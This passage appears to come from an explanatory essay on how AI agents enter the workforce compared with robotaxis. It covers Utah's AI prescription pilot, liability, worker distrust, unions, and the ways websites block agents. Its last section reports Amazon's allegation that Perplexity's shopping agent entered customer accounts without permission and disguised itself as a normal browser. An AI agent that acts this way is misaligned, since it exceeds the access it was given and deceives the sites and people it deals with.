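Robotaxi companies also removed their supervisors in stages, but they had no equivalent of the second stage. That stage is possible in this pilot because most of the errors are slow to do harm and easy to correct. A physician who finds a bad acne prescription days later can still tell the patient to stop using the cream, whereas reviewing a collision afterward doesn't help the person the car hit.

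The numbers are small, however. By the rule Kalra and Paddock used for cars, 500 patients without a serious error would show only that such errors affect fewer than about one patient in 170. That may be enough for acne cream, but it would be far too weak for a heart drug. Sampling also finds rare errors slowly. If one prescription in 1,000 were harmful and physicians checked 10% of all prescriptions, they would find only about one harmful prescription for every 10,000 written. Patient complaints would probably reveal the problem first. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore requires companies to report a severe injury within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

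Utah has also settled who is responsible for an agent's errors more clearly than most places have. Patients can still sue for malpractice, and each company must have insurance that explicitly covers errors by its AI, or enough money to pay claims itself. A licensed physician's name goes on every prescription. In the third stage, that physician may never have seen most of those prescriptions, and so would have less chance to prevent an error than Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash, who could brake.

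Licensing has delayed these agents and changed their form. More than three months after the agreement, a physician still had to approve every prescription renewal by Doctronic's AI, and the permission covers only Utah.

### Do distrust and unions keep agents out of work?

In a 2025 survey by the marketing company Omnisend, about two-thirds of shoppers said they wouldn't let AI buy things for them even if it found a better deal. As in surveys about robotaxis, most respondents had probably never tried the technology, so their answers may change.

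Distrust doesn't always prevent use. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, but 84% were using the tools or planning to, up from 76% the year before. Programmers can use a tool they don't trust because they can check its work before relying on it, whereas a robotaxi passenger has to trust the car before the ride begins.

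Unions have mostly won conditions on how employers use AI. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and their contract says studios can't require them to use AI. Video game performers struck for about 11 months until June 2025 and won rules on consent and disclosure when companies make digital copies of them. Both disputes were about AI that produces creative work, so they are only indirect evidence about software agents.

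In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system that answered phone calls. The staff union challenged the cuts and said calls were rising, not falling. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, but it kept expanding its use of AI.

Union opposition has changed the terms on which some employers use AI, but there is no well-known case of it keeping an agent out of a whole state. The Teamsters have achieved more against robotaxis in New York and Massachusetts, where the unions only had to block a change in the law. An employer can usually introduce an office agent without one.

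### What is an agent's traffic cone?

The nearest equivalent is a website that blocks agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon said the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same access as the user. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon's customer accounts, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold. eBay changed its terms in February 2026 to ban shopping agents that it hasn't approved.

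Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools and earns money from ads that an agent might ignore, so it has reasons besides security to keep out a rival's agent. Its motives differ from those of the San Francisco protesters, but the effect is similar, because someone who controls the place where an agent works can stop it there. Blocking has also changed how developers build agents. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a standard that lets agents buy from shops that have agreed to accept them.

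A city can see a driverless car much more easily than it can see an agent. The car uses public streets and has a number plate and its owner's name on the side. When it blocks a fire engine, the crew knows immediately which company to call. An agent runs in a data centre, possibly in another country, and can look like any other customer to a website. If an agent rejects someone's refund request or job application, that person may never learn that an agent was involved, so they can complain only to the firm that used it.

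Local officials also have few permissions they can withdraw from software agents. California could order Waymo off its freeways because the state decides who drives on public roads, but most agents work inside private companies' systems, where a city has no such control. The developer that runs the model, the firm that gave the agent its access, and the websites and banks it has to use can stop it quickly. The fire chief who objected to robotaxis in San Francisco had no financial stake in them, but most of these organisations make money when agents do more work.
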